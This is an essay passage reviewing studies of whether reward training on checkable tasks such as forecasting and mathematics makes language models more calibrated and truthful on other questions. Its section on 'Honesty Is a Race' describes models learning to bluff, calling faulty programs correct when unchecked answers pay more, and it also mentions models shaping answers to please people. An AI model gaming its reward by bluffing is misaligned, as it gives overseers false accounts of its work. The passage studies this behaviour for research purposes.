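Even if no check covers an unsettled question, training on settled ones might improve a model's answers to it. OpenForecaster, the model trained on questions from news articles, offers some evidence. For each question it wrote a short answer and a probability *q* that the answer was right. The calibration part of its reward was 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance *P* of being right, the expected score is

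2*Pq* − *q*²

The expected reward is highest when the stated probability *q* equals *P*, the chance that the answer is right, as with any proper scoring rule. But a guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated as 10%, receives an average reward of only 0.01. When the researchers used this score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with a probability near zero about 40% of the time. Adding one point for a right answer raised the expected reward for that guess to 0.11 without changing the best probability to state, and "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. Rewarding only right answers made the calibration score worse than it would have been if the model had stated 0% every time. Training on real events therefore did not make the model's stated probabilities well calibrated unless the reward also scored them.

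*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that the final model was also better calibrated on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which cover science and other academic subjects. The model had trained on news events, so the improvement carried over to other kinds of questions. This could make the model more useful, since a developer can have it say "I don't know" when its stated probability is low. But these tests have answer keys and require the model to estimate whether a short answer is right, so they don't show how well it would judge an ethical argument.

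The researchers also measured consistency on questions about events up to 2028, using the arbitrage measure. Lower is better.

| Rule | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| Conditional | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% |
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| All ten rules | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

The paper's main text reports a larger overall improvement, 44%, but its detailed results and the developers' later summary, *OpenForecaster*, both give 15%. The negation result is roughly what a model would get if it gave an event a 50% probability and its negation 70% before training, then 50% and 74% afterward. The researchers don't explain why this result got worse. It may be because most training questions asked for a name or a place, so the model seldom had to judge a yes-or-no statement.

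Forecasting skill did not carry over well even between free-answer and yes-or-no questions. In a separate experiment, training on 20,000 free-answer questions raised the calibration score on other free-answer questions from −0.009 to 0.086, while training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions raised it only to 0.004. Free-answer training alone did not improve yes-or-no forecasts on Metaculus either. Both tasks involve predicting events from the news, so the weak transfer between them is a reason not to expect much improvement in philosophy.

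### Testing for truth-seeking

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a January 2026 study from the Anthropic Fellows programme, looked for carry-over between more varied tasks. It defined truth-seeking as a model's ability to use reasoning to challenge what it already believes. The study identified seven ways to fail at this, including repeating common wisdom and hiding confusion, and found potentially useful measures for six.

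One of the six, a test for confirmation bias, can be run without knowing the correct answers. Suppose a model gives many claims a 70% chance before it reasons about them. Reasoning may raise some of those probabilities and lower others, but without bias the changes should average zero. If claims that start at 70% usually end higher, and claims that start at 30% usually end lower, the reasoning is mostly reinforcing the model's initial estimates. Models with more of this bias did worse at forecasting and at reviewing academic papers.

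The measure that failed was meant to give vague answers a kind of verdict. The researchers gave a model's answer to a second model and measured whether it helped the second model predict outside facts, such as web search results. An answer that said something definite about the world should have helped. But the scores depended heavily on which model made the predictions, and they had zero correlation with human voters' ratings of the models. The disagreement between predicting models is the more serious problem, because human votes are a questionable standard for truth. A better design might still work, since the researchers suspect that superficial overlaps in wording distorted the scores.

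They also trained models on one measure and tested them on others. About half the time, the training was useless or harmful. Only two combinations showed significant carry-over, and neither crossed from one field to another:

- Training for consistency on conceptual questions made models better at clearing up conceptual confusion.
- Training for accuracy in forecasting made forecasts more consistent.

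More encouragingly, the study found that training on forecasting with Brier rewards also made models less likely to shape their answers around what people would find acceptable. This roughly fits premise 4, that the habit of being right carries over to questions without a verdict. However, the training combined poorly with another useful method, which rewarded models for covering the considerations in human-written arguments.

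The study also found zero correlation between accuracy in forecasting and accuracy in academic review. It compared different instructions to the models, averaging the results for each over about ten models. Instructions that helped with one task therefore did not tend to help with the other. This does not show that training on one task would fail to help with the other.

The authors describe the work as "stage-setting" and caution against treating it as conclusive. Some of the measures rely on judge models, and the authors don't know whether the judges would still agree with people after models were trained against them. They released their software as an early test version, described in *Gym-Like Environment for LM Truth-Seeking*. The results are a reason to doubt that truth-seeking is a single skill, but they are too preliminary to rule it out.

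### From mathematics to other subjects

More researchers have tested whether training on mathematics improves a model's other abilities. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. They trained one with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers, and the other to imitate a larger model's correct solutions.

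| Test | Before training | Reinforcement | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| HaluEval (recognizing invented claims) | 35.7% | 40.7% | 2.3% |

Reinforcement improved performance on all four tests, while imitation hurt performance on three. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern among more than 20 existing models. HaluEval, the test that comes closest to measuring honesty, asks yes-or-no questions, so scores below 50% suggest that the models often failed to give a usable answer. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to answer in the required format.

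Results on other tests differ about which subjects benefit. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematics training raised average puzzle scores from about 9% to as much as 24% but worsened programming performance. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training a 4-billion-parameter model in other subjects helped it little in logic or puzzles and only moderately in science.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that training in other fields improved a model most in mathematics, programming and science. It suggests that the model had already learned a great deal about these subjects in pretraining, and that reinforcement learning made this knowledge easier to use. If so, practice in mathematics could help a model use what it has read about ethics, but it wouldn't show the model which of the conflicting views it has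 read are true.

Carry-over can also occur without a verifiable reward. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that improved from 26.5 to 64.2 on Arena-Hard, a test judged by a model, after training on mathematics problems scored by a fixed check. The model reached 65.8 when a reward model scored answers to the same kind of problems, and 76.3 when training combined ordinary chat requests with mathematics scored by the fixed check. The improvement may therefore come more from practice at working through problems than from the reliability of the verdict. Some of it may also reflect the judge's preferences, as with DeepSeek-R1's score on this test.

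Evidence on formal checking is narrower. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model that learned to find counterexamples a program could check also improved on four standard mathematics tests it had not trained on. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, not from the imitation stage before it. This suggests that training on machine-checked tasks helps with ordinary mathematics, but it doesn't show that the benefit extends to questions outside mathematics.

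### When checkable rewards teach bluffing

Training on verifiable rewards can make a model less honest if the training also rewards answers that nobody has checked. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) gives the example of a model that inspects computer programs. The model can call a program buggy and give an input that makes it fail, which another program can verify. The model can also call the program correct, but tests can't prove that.

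Suppose a model receives a reward of *b* whenever it answers "correct" and *r* for a bug report with a valid example. If it finds a valid example in a share *p* of its attempts, trying to report a bug in a faulty program gives an average reward of *pr*, while calling the program correct always gives *b*. The model should therefore learn to call faulty programs correct if *pr* is less than *b*. One of their models had a success rate of 73.5%, so if *b* and *r* were both 1, trying to report the bug would give an average reward of 0.735, and calling the program correct would give 1. For honest attempts to give at least as much reward on average, *r* would have to be at least 1.36 times *b*.

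The experiments mostly agreed with this rule. They covered programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics, where the unchecked answer was "I don't know". No run ended in bluffing when the honest attempt earned more reward on average at the start. Some runs slightly below the threshold also recovered, because the model got better at finding valid answers before it stopped trying. Models below the threshold did not recover when the researchers replaced the checker with random rewards of the same average value, so the real checker helped honesty by rewarding improvement.

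Raising the reward for bug reports too far caused the opposite error. When an honest attempt earned about three times as much reward as a bluff on average, two models called roughly half of correct programs buggy. In one of the logic experiments, training that had taught a model to bluff changed what it reported more than its ability to recognize the right answer, which the researchers could still read from its internal activity.

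Bottman and Oblomkov used small models and deliberately rewarded unchecked answers, so their results don't show how often this happens in commercial training. But many real tasks combine claims that a program can check with claims that it can't. A model that writes a research report might get a reward for accurate citations and a fixed reward for writing "there is no strong counterargument". Checking the citations would not make the claim about counterarguments honest.

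### How well premise 4 holds up

The evidence supports a limited version of premise 4. Reinforcement on checkable questions can improve reasoning and calibration on other questions, especially similar ones. The evidence does not support the broader hope that a model rewarded for being right on proofs and forecasts will become reliably truthful about everything else. Improvements carried over only weakly between two kinds of forecasting question, and the bluffing experiments show that a model can learn honesty or dishonesty depending on how unchecked claims are rewarded.

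No experiment can test the premise directly on questions that never get a verdict, because nobody could score the answers. The closest substitute is to use questions that have verdicts and withhold those verdicts from the model. Researchers could train one copy of a model on proofs and forecasts, and another on the same questions with a persuadable judge scoring the answers. They could then compare the two on historical disputes that later evidence settled and that neither copy had read about. If the first copy did clearly better across several unrelated fields, that would be much stronger evidence than any result so far, though it would still come from questions that turned out to have answers.
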